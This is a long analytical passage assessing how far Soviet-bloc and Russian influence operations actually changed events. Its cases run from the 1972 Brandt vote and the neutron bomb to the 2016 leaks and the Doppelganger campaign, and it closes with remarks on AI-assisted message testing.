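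The archive that holds the Stasi's files has given accounts of the case that differ in certainty. Its online collection, the Stasi-Mediathek, says without qualification that the Stasi bribed two deputies. Its 2013 expert report for the Bundestag, the German parliament, says only that Wagner "very likely" had a major influence on the vote. That judgement rests on the prosecutors' findings, which drew partly on statements by Stasi officers. The surviving files contain nothing about what either man did in April 1972. The best evidence from the time is a transcript from two weeks after the vote, in which East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, told his Romanian counterpart that his side had taken "certain measures" to support Brandt, but didn't say what they were.

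Steiner might have abstained without being paid, since he first said that he had wanted to save the treaties. The Social Democrats may also have paid him. Brandt's widow recalled that when Brandt heard about the Stasi's payment he said, "Then he collected twice." In 1978 *Der Spiegel* reported that Ingeborg Geisendörfer, a Bavarian deputy who favoured the treaties, had told the magazine that she too had abstained. She denied this and won an injunction against *Der Spiegel*. If the other two abstentions came from her and somebody other than Wagner, the Stasi's money made no difference.

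The Stasi almost certainly paid Steiner and probably paid Wagner. The odds that these payments kept Brandt in office are perhaps somewhat better than even. His survival had large consequences, at least in the short run. Parliament ratified the Moscow and Warsaw treaties in May, his party won its best result ever in November, and 47 states recognised East Germany in 1973 alone. But a Barzel government with a majority of one or two might soon have fallen, and the treaties might have passed after a new election.

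This was bribery, not disinformation, so it isn't evidence of how well the Stasi could persuade people. The HVA had tried disinformation against Brandt in 1959, when it planned to present him as a former Gestapo agent at a press conference. It arrested Georg Angerer, a Leipzig typesetter who had known Brandt in exile in Norway, and interrogated him for half a year. Angerer wrote 54 pages of abuse about Brandt, but none of it linked Brandt to the Gestapo, and the HVA never held the press conference. In 1974 the HVA accidentally helped end Brandt's chancellorship when he resigned after West German police arrested Günter Guillaume, its spy on his staff.

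### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 *The Washington Post* revealed American plans for a neutron warhead, which kills mainly by radiation and does less blast damage than other nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to keep it out of Western Europe, so its front organisations mobilised large demonstrations there and its propaganda described the warhead as a capitalist weapon that killed people and spared property. President Jimmy Carter deferred production in April 1978.

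Gentry's *Belated Success* (2022) calls this an "unambiguous" success for Moscow. The testimony about the decision is better than in most cases. According to War on the Rocks' *Russian Active Measures in Germany and the United States* (2017), White House staff admitted that Carter was vulnerable to Soviet propaganda on the issue. Robert Gates, who then worked for the National Security Council, said that the propaganda contributed to Carter's decision.

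Even if propaganda contributed, as Gates claims, Carter might not have gone ahead without it. An American newspaper had started the argument, and many West Germans had their own reasons to dislike a weapon designed for use on their soil. Their chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, backed the warhead in private but risked serious political damage if he said so in public. Soviet propaganda increased that risk but did not create it. Carter was reluctant to build the warhead for allies who wouldn't openly ask for it.

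Gentry weakens his case by saying that the Soviets, as part of the same effort, invented the idea that a nuclear war would cause a "nuclear winter". Scientists proposed that idea in 1982 and 1983, so it can't have influenced Carter in 1978.

The Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb probably helped bring about Carter's deferral of production, but nobody has shown that it was necessary. The most useful evidence would be memos from Carter's advisers describing what worried him in the weeks before he decided. Moscow's gain was also partial, because Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981, though the United States never deployed the weapon in Europe.

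### NATO's missiles

Moscow used many of the same organisations, on a larger scale, to fight NATO's next nuclear decision, but failed to stop it. In December 1979 NATO agreed to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless arms talks made them unnecessary. According to Gentry, the KGB code-named its long-running support of Western peace movements MARS, and the Stasi called its own version PEACEWAR. The World Peace Council, a Soviet front, acquired an American affiliate in 1979. War on the Rocks reports that in 1982 this affiliate persuaded the committee coordinating mass protests around a UN disarmament session to focus on American and NATO missiles and leave Soviet ones aside.

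Historians disagree about how far Moscow directed the wider peace movement. Gerhard Wettig attributes the protests largely to a Soviet campaign. Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann reply that the movement was independent and that its members had their own reasons to fear new nuclear weapons in their countries. The KGB and the Stasi credited themselves with "important contributions" to the movement's growth, but they would have had reason to claim some credit for any movement that large. A better test would compare local groups with and without communist organisers, to see whether those with them drew different crowds or were less willing to criticise Soviet missiles.

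The Soviet campaign against new American missiles in West Germany failed in its main aim of keeping them out. Helmut Kohl, who supported the missiles, won the election of March 1983, and the first ones arrived later that year. A 1987 treaty eventually removed them, but this is hard to count as a delayed Soviet success because the Soviet Union had to destroy far more missiles than the United States did.

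The contrast with the neutron bomb suggests that a campaign's size mattered less than whether the decision had already been made. Carter was still making up his mind in 1978. By 1983, NATO's governments had been publicly committed for more than three years, and backing down would have looked like surrender.

### Ronald Reagan and other American elections

According to Gentry, the Soviet leadership made Reagan's defeat the main task of Service A and the KGB's American stations in 1983. KGB headquarters told its three American stations to recruit agents inside the headquarters of either party, because it preferred any other candidate to Reagan, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside the disinformation forever war*. The KGB also spread the slogan "Reagan Means War" and organised at least one rally against him, in San Francisco.

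Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. We can't rule out that the slogan lost him some votes, but it would have had to lose him millions to change the result, so the campaign almost certainly failed.

Other Soviet-bloc attempts to influence US elections were no more effective. The Soviet ambassador offered help to Adlai Stevenson in 1960 and to Hubert Humphrey in 1968, and both declined. In 1964 Czechoslovak intelligence printed thousands of pamphlets depicting Barry Goldwater as a racist, but he lost by too large a margin for the pamphlets to have decided the election.

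Gentry allows one possible exception. After Stevenson turned the Soviets down, Nikita Khrushchev told the KGB's Washington station to find ways to help John F. Kennedy, who won the popular vote by only about 113,000. Even a small influence could have mattered in a race that close, but Gentry gives no evidence of what the station then did.

### Indonesia

The Czechoslovak intelligence service began operation "Karno" in 1964 to turn Indonesia against the United States. Martin Slávik's account in *Communist Intelligence service successes* (Minulost.cz) draws on the text of a display panel from a "hall of fame" that the service opened in 1977 and showed to foreign delegations.

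According to the panel, an agent's press agency in Jakarta published anti-American material, and other Indonesian media picked it up. Crowds then gathered outside the American embassy with banners calling Ambassador Howard Jones a CIA spy. The service credited the operation with the expulsion of Bill Palmer, an American film distributor, and the departure of American military instructors. It also claimed the nationalisation of all American companies and a break in diplomatic relations.

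Diplomatic relations did not end, and the embassy stayed open and reported to Washington on the massacres that began in late 1965. The panel's other claims also leave out Indonesia's president, Sukarno, who had his own quarrel with Washington, mainly over his attempt to break up Malaysia. In March 1964 he publicly told the United States to "go to hell" with its aid. The operation may have sharpened a hostility he was already encouraging, but there is no evidence that it changed any of his decisions. Indonesian government papers on Palmer's expulsion would be the best place to look for it.

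The events that followed were a disaster for the Soviet bloc. After soldiers murdered six army generals on 1 October 1965, General Suharto took control and blamed the Communist Party. Over the following months the army and its allies killed between half a million and two million people, by the estimates Slávik cites, and the government banned the party in 1966. Slávik writes that it would be unfair to blame this solely on the disinformation campaign, and the army's long rivalry with the communists explains far more of it. When the service built its hall of fame a decade later, it still presented "Karno" as one of its best operations.

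### The emails of 2016

In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published them. Russia's troll accounts had no measurable effect on the voters who might have seen them, but the emails were genuine, and the American press covered them for weeks.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies political communication, argued in her 2018 book *Cyberwar* that the leaks probably helped elect Donald Trump. She found that they affected which stories the press covered and what moderators asked in the debates. One question concerned a private speech in which Clinton had said politicians need both a public and a private position. People who watched the later debates were more likely to think she said one thing in public and another in private.

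The political scientist Dov Levin reached a similar conclusion from different evidence, according to HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections*. In surveys, people who had looked at the leaked documents were more likely to vote for Trump. Google searches suggested that many people in swing states had looked at them, and Levin thinks the resulting swing was enough to decide the election.

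But people who already disliked Clinton had more reason to look for her campaign's emails, so their votes for Trump may reflect opinions they held beforehand. Jamieson's comparison has a similar weakness, since people who watch every debate differ from people who don't. Clinton was also losing votes for other reasons. Eleven days before the election, the FBI announced that it was reviewing newly found emails related to her private server, which many voters could easily have confused with the stolen ones.

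The result was so close that the argument is hard to settle. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, and Clinton would have won the election if fewer than four in every thousand voters in each of those states had switched from Trump to her. If news about the leaks reached 40% of voters, and half of those weren't already supporting Trump, a persuasion rate of 2% would have been enough to decide the election. That is lower than the rates researchers have found for partisan broadcasts, but higher than the zero they found for most campaign contact in American general elections.

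No survey taken at the time could detect such a small effect. Even if people had heard about the leaks at random, simply comparing those who had with those who hadn't would have required about 240,000 respondents for a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. The leaks may well have decided the election, but the evidence doesn't support a confident conclusion either way.

### What foreign help is worth on average

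Studying many elections together can partly make up for the uncertainty about any one of them. *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) covers 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000. The two powers intervened in about one in nine competitive elections for national leaders. Their methods included secret funding, as when the Soviet Union backed a candidate in Venezuela in 1958, and public threats to cut off aid if the side they opposed won.

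In a summary for his publisher, Levin reported that interventions raised the vote share of the side they helped by about three percentage points on average. If those votes come from the main opponent, the gap between the two changes by about six points. He also found that open interventions worked significantly better than covert ones, which surprised people who expected voters to resent foreign interference.

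Levin's explanation starts with how a great power and a local politician choose each other. Politicians who expect to win don't want the embarrassment or obligations of foreign help, and foreign governments don't want to waste effort on hopeless candidates, so interventions cluster in close races. The local politician also advises on methods. In 1953 West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, pressed the United States for public support. In Thailand in 1969, the side that received American help insisted on secrecy because "a leak would destroy them".

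Covert interventions do worse than open ones. An open intervener can make promises and threats to the whole electorate, while a covert one has to keep its help small enough to hide. But secrecy may not explain the whole difference. Great powers tend to choose it when they expect voters to react badly, so some covert campaigns were probably harder to win from the start.

The three-point average also depends on how well Levin adjusted for everything else that affects an election. A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, thought it extremely difficult to separate an intervention's effect from other influences on voters, including in Levin's work. The average is too high if great powers tend to back parties that are already gaining support, and too low if they tend to help parties in trouble.

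Forgers and trolls hide their sponsor, so Levin's results suggest their average effect is below three points. Even that may be too high, because his covert category includes cash and other help to real parties, which disinformation alone doesn't provide. Levin told the website E-International Relations that great powers usually know too little about another country's politics to succeed without a knowledgeable local partner.

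### Effects that a list of cases might miss

Gentry thinks operations shouldn't be judged one by one, because Soviet planners expected many to fail and counted on the cumulative effect. He relies heavily on Yuri Bezmenov, who defected in 1970 and later wrote that "demoralizing" a country takes 15 to 20 years, the time needed to educate a new generation. According to Gentry, America's racial tensions, polarised politics and left-leaning universities match what Service A set out to produce, so the campaign may have succeeded after the Soviet Union collapsed.

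Gentry calls his article speculative and says it generates a theory but doesn't test it. His method, "backcasting", assumes an outcome and asks what could have led to it. This can identify possible causes, but it can't show that America would be less divided if the KGB had never existed. The aims he attributes to Service A are also so broad that almost any American trouble would fit them.

In one of Gentry's examples, the KGB paid the publisher of an early book suggesting that Lee Harvey Oswald had not killed Kennedy on his own initiative. Gentry cites a 1976 Gallup poll in which 81% of Americans thought that Oswald had accomplices. But in the week after the assassination, before the book existed, Gallup found that 52% thought other people were involved. The KGB's work can explain at most part of the 29-point increase. Vietnam, Watergate and the Senate's revelations about real CIA assassination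 plots probably account for much of the rest.

The KGB's main targets were the United States and West Germany. If decades of active measures had divided their societies, both should have become more polarised than countries Moscow mostly ignored. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured dislike between supporters of rival parties in twelve rich countries from about 1980. This dislike rose fastest in the United States and fell in Germany. The result counts against a strong general effect, though it can't rule out a small one in America.

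The case for slow accumulation also depends on how long each effect lasts. If propaganda moves opinion by 0.1 percentage points a year and none of the shift fades, the total after 30 years is three points, enough to swing many elections. If instead 60% of the accumulated shift fades each year, the total levels off at about 0.17 points. In the AI experiments most of the shift disappeared within a month, but a rumour that people keep repeating can last much longer, as the AIDS story did. Repeated surveys of the same people over several years would show which pattern is more common.

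Some of the damage may be to trust, which no study of a single decision would measure. The Steiner affair is a plausible example. When parliament debated the inquiry's report in 1974, Wolfgang Schäuble said for the opposition that only full disclosure could repair some of the lost confidence in democracy. If he was right that confidence had been lost, surveys should show a sudden drop in trust in parliament in the summer of 1973 that the earlier trend doesn't explain. To show that propaganda had done similar damage, researchers would need to find that trust fell further where planted stories had circulated than in similar places where they hadn't.

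The best operations may also still be secret, in which case the known cases are mostly failures. This is a reasonable worry, because in the Brandt vote the Stasi's payment to Steiner stayed hidden for almost 20 years, and Wagner's name came out only in 2000. HVA officers shredded most of their files, so there may be similar cases that nobody will ever document.

But big successes are hard to keep secret. Honecker hinted at his within two weeks, and Wolf described the payment in his memoirs. The Czechoslovak service displayed the operations it was proudest of on a wall. It left out Neptun, whose author had defected, but it had good reason to include any major victory when choosing what to show its allies.

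Historians could estimate how many operations remain undiscovered with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that defectors described 50 operations, archives opened later document 40, and 20 appear in both. The archives then contain 40% of the operations that defectors knew about. If they contain the same share of all operations, the total is 40 divided by 0.4, or 100. The two sources together reveal 70, so 30 remain undiscovered. This assumes that operations known to defectors were no more likely than others to survive in the files, which may be wrong. The method also can't estimate how much the undiscovered operations achieved.

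### What the likeliest successes have in common

The three cases with the best claim to have changed something differ from the other three in several ways.

| Case | Who had to act differently | What the campaign used | Was the decision close? | Did the campaign change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt vote, 1972 | Two deputies | Money | Yes | More likely than not |
| Neutron bomb, 1977–78 | One president | Protests against a real weapon | Yes | It probably contributed |
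| 2016 election | Under 0.4% of voters in three states | Genuine emails | Yes | Possibly |
| Indonesia, 1964–65 | Sukarno and his ministers | Planted stories | No, Sukarno was already hostile | Unproven |
| NATO missiles, 1979–83 | Several governments | Protests against real weapons | No, they were publicly committed | No |
| Reagan's re-election, 1984 | Millions of voters | Slogans and a rally | No | No |

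In the three likelier successes, only a few people had to act differently, and the decision was close. None depended mainly on an invented story. The 2016 emails were genuine, and the neutron warhead did kill mainly by radiation. But true material does not guarantee success. In 2019 the Labour Party built part of its campaign on British trade papers that Russian operators had leaked. The papers were apparently genuine, and Labour lost heavily.

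More text to distribute would have made little difference in most of these cases. The HVA needed to know which deputies were desperate for money, and it learned about Wagner's debts from a journalist he talked to. In 2016 the Russians needed access to private email accounts. An AI system that could find such deputies or break into email accounts would have been more useful than one that wrote good propaganda.

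A close result is less reliable evidence that a campaign worked than it seems. Any small influence can tip a close decision, so people looking for foreign interference start with close decisions, and their lists will include many of them whether or not the campaigns worked. A close result also has many causes that were each decisive. Barzel lost by two votes, so anything else that took two supporters from him that spring decided the outcome as much as the Stasi's money did.

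## Why the services reported success

Intelligence services recorded far more successes than historians can confirm. Operation "Karno", which Czechoslovak officers put on their wall of fame, is one example, and a Moscow contractor was doing the same for the Kremlin as recently as 2024. Most of these reports didn't require anyone to lie. An officer could easily show that he had been busy and that his stories had appeared in print. He had almost no way of finding out what the stories had changed, and neither he nor his superiors gained much by asking.

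### Order 0066

In April 1982, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov's Order 0066 made active measures a duty for all foreign intelligence staff. Vasili Mitrokhin summarised the order in *KGB Active Measures in Southwest Asia in 1980-82* (2004), a compilation from his notes on KGB files. Young officers were to acquire a taste for the work, but his summary doesn't explain how to tell a good measure from a useless one. The notes also include a KGB definition of effectiveness as a "coefficient of utility", meaning the greatest result for the least effort, but no method of measuring the result.

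The order also made reports harder to check. If each of the roughly 15,000 officers had reported one active measure a year, the 80 or so people at Service A's headquarters would each have had almost 190 reports to assess.

KGB stations were counting their output before the order. The station in Pakistan placed 239 articles in 1980 and 216 in the first half of 1981 in *Niva*, an Islamabad periodical it controlled. Officers in Bangladesh planted 56 items about Afghanistan in two months. Headquarters praised the effort of the Colombo station's head, citing his skilful methods, his involvement of the whole staff and his agents' substantial output.

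Reports also became more favorable on their way up to headquarters. Suppose that 20 stations each run a campaign that has no effect, and opinion happens to move Moscow's way in ten of the countries and against it in the other ten. If the first ten stations report the change in opinion and the others report only how many articles they placed, headquarters will read ten accounts of success and none of failure. In a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), Thomas Rid says that Cold War officers overstated how clearly they could show an effect, and later admitted doing it for money and promotions.

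The files do record some failures. Officers noted that their articles in Bangladesh hadn't worked and that most people there still condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1981 *Patriot*, the Delhi newspaper that had a part in the AIDS rumour, ran a planted story about a mutiny in the Pakistani army, and the Soviet agency TASS was the only news agency to pick it up. *Niva* sometimes printed criticism of the Soviet Union even though the KGB controlled it. But the station in Bangladesh responded to failure by trying a new theme, which gave it more activity to report. Mitrokhin had also turned against the KGB by the time he copied these files, so he may have noted its failures more readily than an officer would have.

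Rewarding initiative could make proposals more reckless. In May 1981 the head of the Delhi station suggested active measures. According to Mitrokhin, his reasoning was that a war between India and Pakistan would help the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Headquarters asked other departments for their views instead of rebuking him, and later asked its stations in Tehran and Islamabad how to worsen relations between Iran and Pakistan, "even to the extent of causing open hostilities".

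### Credit for other people's quarrels

In May 1971 a former Czechoslovak intelligence major testified before the US Senate Internal Security Subcommittee under the name Lawrence Britt. The career he described, including two years as deputy chief of Prague's disinformation department, is Ladislav Bittman's. He called most of his department's operations "parasites on the existing anti-American movements" (*Testimony of Lawrence Britt*, 1971).

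He acknowledged that the pamphlets against Barry Goldwater in 1964 were a tiny part of American opposition to the candidate. In Panama, Czechoslovak intelligence used agents from Mexico to stir up riots in 1965, a year after several people died in clashes between students and American soldiers. It wanted to repeat the riots every year, but nothing happened in 1966 and it gave up. An officer who reported on the operation in 1965 could honestly have called it a success.

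Bittman's department was also badly placed to learn what its work achieved. It wrote the forgeries, but other departments delivered them through agents whose names his officers weren't allowed to know. Those departments disliked the work because it endangered agents they needed for gathering information. His officers therefore had to rely largely on the press to learn an operation's results. Until 1963, an officer had to rewrite every proposal to satisfy a Soviet adviser before his own chief saw it, so he had good reason to propose whatever Moscow already liked.

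Andropov gave the head of the KGB's Pakistan station a testimonial for Operation "Tarakany" (Cockroaches). The KGB had planted stories that an American medical research centre in Lahore was developing germ weapons, and arranged for protest letters to the World Health Organization that appeared to come from Pakistani doctors. Pakistan expelled the centre's American head, David Nelin, in early 1982. Nelin blamed intrigues by Pakistani colleagues and named two of them. The KGB's stories may have given his rivals something to use against him, but the file as Mitrokhin describes it contains nothing from the Pakistani officials who made the decision. Soviet newspapers reprinted many of the planted items, and officers filed the cuttings with the original disinformation, so part of the evidence of success was the KGB's own stories.

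The same notes credit the KGB with helping to wreck Pakistan's attempts to improve relations with India in 1981. But the two countries had fought three wars since 1947, both claimed Kashmir, and their talks often failed without Soviet interference.

### The Social Design Agency

The fullest modern record of such reporting comes from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations company that specialised in election campaigns. With a sister company, Structura, it ran the operation that Western researchers named Doppelganger. The operation began in 2022 and aimed mainly to weaken support for Ukraine. Its staff copied the websites of newspapers such as *The Washington Post*, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* and published fake articles on the copies under real journalists' names. The other links on the copied pages led to the real newspaper.

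In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Estonian news site Delfi. On 4 September American prosecutors published a separate set of documents when they seized 32 of the operation's web addresses. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written by an FBI agent, quotes notes by the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, on at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration.

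Those notes show what the client rewarded, because Sergei Kiriyenko, President Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff, attended several of the meetings and Gambashidze recorded which ideas he liked. After one meeting Gambashidze wrote that the agency had submitted articles to Kiriyenko's office and "so far three were well received". In January 2023 he noted that "they are expecting fake news from us every day". Some staff had to produce three or four pictures, videos and memes a day, according to The Record's *DOJ seizes dozens of domains used in Russian influence campaigns*.

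Another line in the notes reads: "Our battlefield is here. That's why men are not in Donbas." If this means the work kept male employees away from the front in Ukraine, those men had an unusually strong reason to make it look important.

The agency's plans set targets at different links of the chain.

| Plan | Target | What the target measures |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in France and Germany | 60,000 comments a month | Production |
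| Comments in 20 Ukrainian regions | 50,000 comments and 10 million encounters a month | Production and exposure |
| News portal for Ukrainians | More than 100 million views in a year | Exposure |
| 200 fake American accounts | One million subscribers within a year | Exposure |
| Campaign in Israel | More Israelis supporting Russia | Belief |
| "Good Old USA", for the 2024 election | A ten-point fall in Joe Biden's approval | Belief |

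Production targets were easy to meet, and staff documented their work by taking a screenshot of each comment as soon as they posted it. A screenshot proves that a comment appeared, but not that anybody read it or that it was still there an hour later.

The exposure targets look like guesses. The planners expected each comment in Ukraine to be seen 200 times and 4% of those views to produce a reaction, or eight reactions per comment. Yet they acknowledged in the same document that most Ukrainians online rejected anything that seemed to favour Russia.

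The targets for belief depended on opinion polls. According to the Justice Department, the agency fed what it collected from the media and influencers into dashboards that tracked trends in public opinion, and used those trends to judge its campaigns. This method compared opinion before and after a campaign, but not with what would have happened without it, so the agency could take credit for any favourable trend.

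### What the agency could show

Rid read the leaked files for his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024). He reports that about 700 of the operation's sites drew some 800,000 views in ten months, or fewer than four per site per day. Sites aimed at Americans drew fewer than 180,000 of those views.

Even if every one of those views came from a different American, half of those people didn't already agree, and the articles persuaded 5% of that half, about the rate for a broadcast, only 4,500 people would have changed their minds. The goal, a ten-point fall in Biden's approval, would have required about 26 million adults to do so. His approval was just under 40% in late 2023, when the agency drew up the plan, and had hardly moved when he left the race the following July.

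The view counts leave out people who read a comment or saw an advertisement without clicking on it, and they probably far outnumbered those who clicked. But the comments gave readers little more information than the Internet Research Agency's tweets had.

The agency also claimed credit for the results of the June 2024 European elections, in which far-right parties did well. But National Rally had already come first in France's European elections in 2014 and 2019, before Doppelganger existed. Alternative for Germany won about 16%, down from above 20% in polls that January, so it lost support while the agency was trying to help it.

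The agency chose issues that were likely to produce such claims. *The Doppelganger Dossier* (2024), emptywheel's blog post on the court exhibits, describes a plan to stoke anger in France at President Emmanuel Macron for raising the retirement age. Most French people opposed the change without prompting. In the United States the agency repeated stories that were already circulating, such as the claim that people around Ukraine's president were buying yachts. Its staff then suggested, without good evidence, that American politicians had picked up their material. Rid told Jurecic and colleagues that the record-keeping was so shallow that he couldn't treat a claim of credit as proof that the agency had even carried out the work.

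*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) assessed more than 3,000 leaked documents for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency and also concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. Its agreement with Rid makes it less likely that he misread the files, but it isn't independent evidence that the files are complete. Nobody has identified the source of the leak. Rid speculates that it could have been an American intelligence service, partly because someone seems to have removed information about American victims. A hostile service would have had reason to pick files that made the Russian agency look foolish. The FBI's documents somewhat reduce this concern, because they overlap with the leak and include ambitious plans as well as embarrassing ones.

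It is also unclear how far the Kremlin was deceived. In July 2022, three months into the meetings, Gambashidze noted that Kiriyenko had called something "an impossible task". The FBI agent took this to mean the campaign. Kiriyenko had also gone back on an earlier agreement to target five countries. He apparently knew that changing opinion abroad was hard, but let the work continue. An agency of little more than 100 people was cheap by a government's standards, and the notes suggest it might also help with Putin's own election campaign. The Kremlin could have kept paying for these reasons, so the agency's survival doesn't prove that anyone believed its reports.

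### Alarm as proof

The agency's best evidence of success was its opponents' reactions. One spreadsheet listed 163 press stories about its work. Rid found reports in which the agency described Western reactions before giving any figures for its own activity, and a promotional video for the Presidential Administration that used the name Doppelganger in its first sentence. East German army officers had similarly cited West German alarm as evidence that their work had succeeded.

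One example is a document in the Justice Department's exhibits titled "Countermeasures by foreign agencies and organizations". In it, the agency's staff wrote that the "collective West" was seriously concerned by the project's effectiveness, and quoted 15 publications. One extract gave an assessment by Meta, the owner of Facebook, that this was Russia's largest and most aggressive covert influence operation since 2017. Another, from *Der Spiegel*, reported that experts at the German foreign ministry had counted more than 50,000 fake accounts and over a million German-language tweets in four weeks. The ministry was counting output, as the agency did, and its total was far larger than the agency's quota of 30,000 comments a month for Germany.

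The staff weren't careful about whose work the extracts described. A passage from Microsoft described celebrities whom "Russia-aligned" operators had tricked into recording video messages, and another described documents probably stolen from the Lithuanian government. Neither named Doppelganger. Different Russian contractors could all have shown their clients the same article.

Alarm in the Western press is also easy to misread from Moscow. In a country where the authorities steer the main newspapers, 15 critical publications in a row would suggest somebody powerful was worried. Western newspapers compete for readers, so one striking report can produce dozens of articles without any minister taking an interest. The agency made a similar mistake in its plan for Israel, which described the mass protests of 2023 against the government's judicial reforms as something like Ukraine's "Maidan" uprising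 or a "colored revolution", terms Russian officials use for revolts they blame on the West.

Rid suggests a thought experiment for judging which press cuttings are useful, in which nobody ever discovered who was behind the stolen Democratic emails or the Internet Research Agency's accounts. Russian military intelligence could still have pointed to weeks of front-page stories about the emails, because journalists were covering their contents. The Internet Research Agency would have had only its engagement figures, which were unimpressive. Almost everything on the Social Design Agency's list would disappear too, because the articles were about the agency, not the stories it wanted people to believe.

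Rid thinks the agency achieved something, because fear of it brought it attention and money. The fear may do further damage if it convinces people that foreigners control their elections. But the agency had promised to reduce support for Ukraine, and 163 articles warning that Russia was spreading lies about Ukraine seem unlikely to have done that.

### Who else gains from a large threat

People who fight disinformation also have budgets and careers at stake. Rid half-jokingly told Jurecic and colleagues that people in Washington, Brussels and Moscow can make money by exaggerating its effects, and that the pay may be best in Washington.

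One way to allow for this is to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. In 1971 Bittman had a book to promote and was talking to senators who wanted to hear about communist agents, but he told them he knew of no American newspaper controlled by a communist service, and that communist disinformation couldn't win the competition with the West. He also warned that a new "espionage paranoia" would help the communist services, which had done best in the fearful atmosphere of the 1950s. Both his department's enemies and Moscow took his expertise seriously. Rid writes that a former head of the KGB's disinformation unit praised Bittman's *The Deception Game*.

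Pamment and Tsurtsumia's assessment is similarly credible. The Swedish agency that published it exists to defend against foreign influence, so a finding that governments had overestimated a famous Russian campaign did not help its case for funding.

Security companies are harder to judge because they have a commercial interest in the threats they describe. Two of the 15 publications on the Social Design Agency's list came from ClearSky and Recorded Future, which sell protection against online threats. That interest doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and other researchers could check the web addresses they published. Their forecasts need more caution. Recorded Future wrote in 2023 that groups like Doppelganger were very likely to use AI increasingly. The prediction was reasonable, but it also gave customers a reason to buy the company's services.

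American officials also emphasised AI. The Justice Department's 2024 announcement of the seizures referred to Russia's use of "cutting edge AI", and records from Meta did suggest that the operators had used AI tools to make images and videos for advertisements. But Rid found only one memo on the subject in the leaked files, a June 2023 document with instructions for staff to make memes in the styles of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. Timing errors in the comment logs suggested that people were posting the comments by hand.

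AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down the campaigns they find. A report about stopping a foreign propagandist shows that a company's model is powerful and that its staff are watching, and it may also help the company argue against rivals whose models anyone can download. But no company wants a reputation for helping the Kremlin, so it also has reason to describe the campaigns as small. OpenAI's 2024 statement that no campaign it had disrupted relied on AI alone fits either motive. Figures that outsiders can check, such as view counts on a named account, are more useful than a company's overall judgement.

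Sceptics can gain as well. Social media companies save money if governments consider the problem minor, and politicians who benefited from a foreign campaign prefer to hear that it did nothing. Rid co-wrote a 2024 article called *Don't Hype the Disinformation Threat*, so the leaked files supported a position he had already taken in public. The low view counts are persuasive because the agency had strong reason to hide them. The "disinformation squared" around the Stasi and AIDS showed that historians should also distrust operators' impressive claims, even when Western experts repeat them.

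### What public unmasking achieves

Even if alarm helps the operators, the agency's own records are the best argument against governments and journalists keeping quiet. According to one document, posting many links to the agency's sites was "ineffective" because social networks treated the links as spam, deleted the comments and blocked the sites. Staff planned to post memes and links to other people's articles instead. A proposal for the United States called for many "perishable" accounts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and the FBI agent thought this was because the platforms kept removing the agency's accounts. Short-lived accounts can't build a following, which was also Secondary Infektion's problem.

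Doppelganger's sites depended heavily on those links, so each blocked link removed one of the few ways to reach them. Search engines generally didn't list the sites, and visitors who went to the bare address of the fake *Washington Post* found a blank or error page, so readers had to arrive through a comment or an advertisement.

Seizing the sites themselves probably did the operators little harm. In June 2023 one of them paid $25.04 to register a French-language site and host it for a month. After some sites aimed at Americans went offline, others with the same names and designs were running at new addresses.

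Pamment and Tsurtsumia conclude that countermeasures against the campaign didn't have their intended effect, and that the agency used them to strengthen its position. This is compatible with the evidence that blocking worked, because the agency's income seems to have depended more on publicity than on readers. Blocking reduced the number of people the campaign reached, but publicity helped the agency sell its services.

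During the Cold War, publicly exposing a forgery sometimes convinced the person whose opinion mattered most. In the mid-1960s, Bittman's department forged three documents to show that the United States was plotting against Tanzania. Tanzania's foreign minister presented them in public, but President Julius Nyerere asked the Americans for proof that they were fake, received it and accepted it. Newspapers across Africa continued the campaign for some time. Bittman thought this was because many editors and politicians wanted the story to be true. An analyst who looked only at the press would have concluded that the American reply had failed.

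The Active Measures Working Group, which publicised the origins of the AIDS rumour, was also a success according to a study from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University. The study attributes this partly to the group's modest aims. The group concentrated on cases it was likely to win and needed few resources. This was sensible, but choosing such cases means that the group's record overstates what exposing an average campaign would achieve. According to the study, others probably could not easily copy the group.

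Rid advises matching publicity to the seriousness of the campaign. Specialists and platforms need the technical details of almost every operation so that they can remove it, but only a serious risk to somebody justifies a front-page story. He suggests that journalists ask whether their article will show the propaganda to more people than would have seen it otherwise. They could also print the view counts near the top. The agency would have found it harder to use an article as evidence of success in its list of 163 if the article had reported fewer than four visits per site per day.

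### Testing campaigns with AI

AI could give operators the evidence that KGB officers lacked. Models can write dozens of versions of a message, and an operator can show them to paid volunteers before releasing any. By a standard rule of thumb, each group in such a test needs about 16 × *σ*² / *d*² people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. On a scale of 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100 people per group, so two groups at $2 a person would cost under $5,000.

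Testing arguments in paid conversations would show an operator which message works better on people who have agreed to read it, but it would reveal much less about the effect of the campaign. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion did. Test results sent to headquarters could therefore mislead the operator's superiors more than a folder of press cuttings would, because the results would be accurate only for paid conversations.

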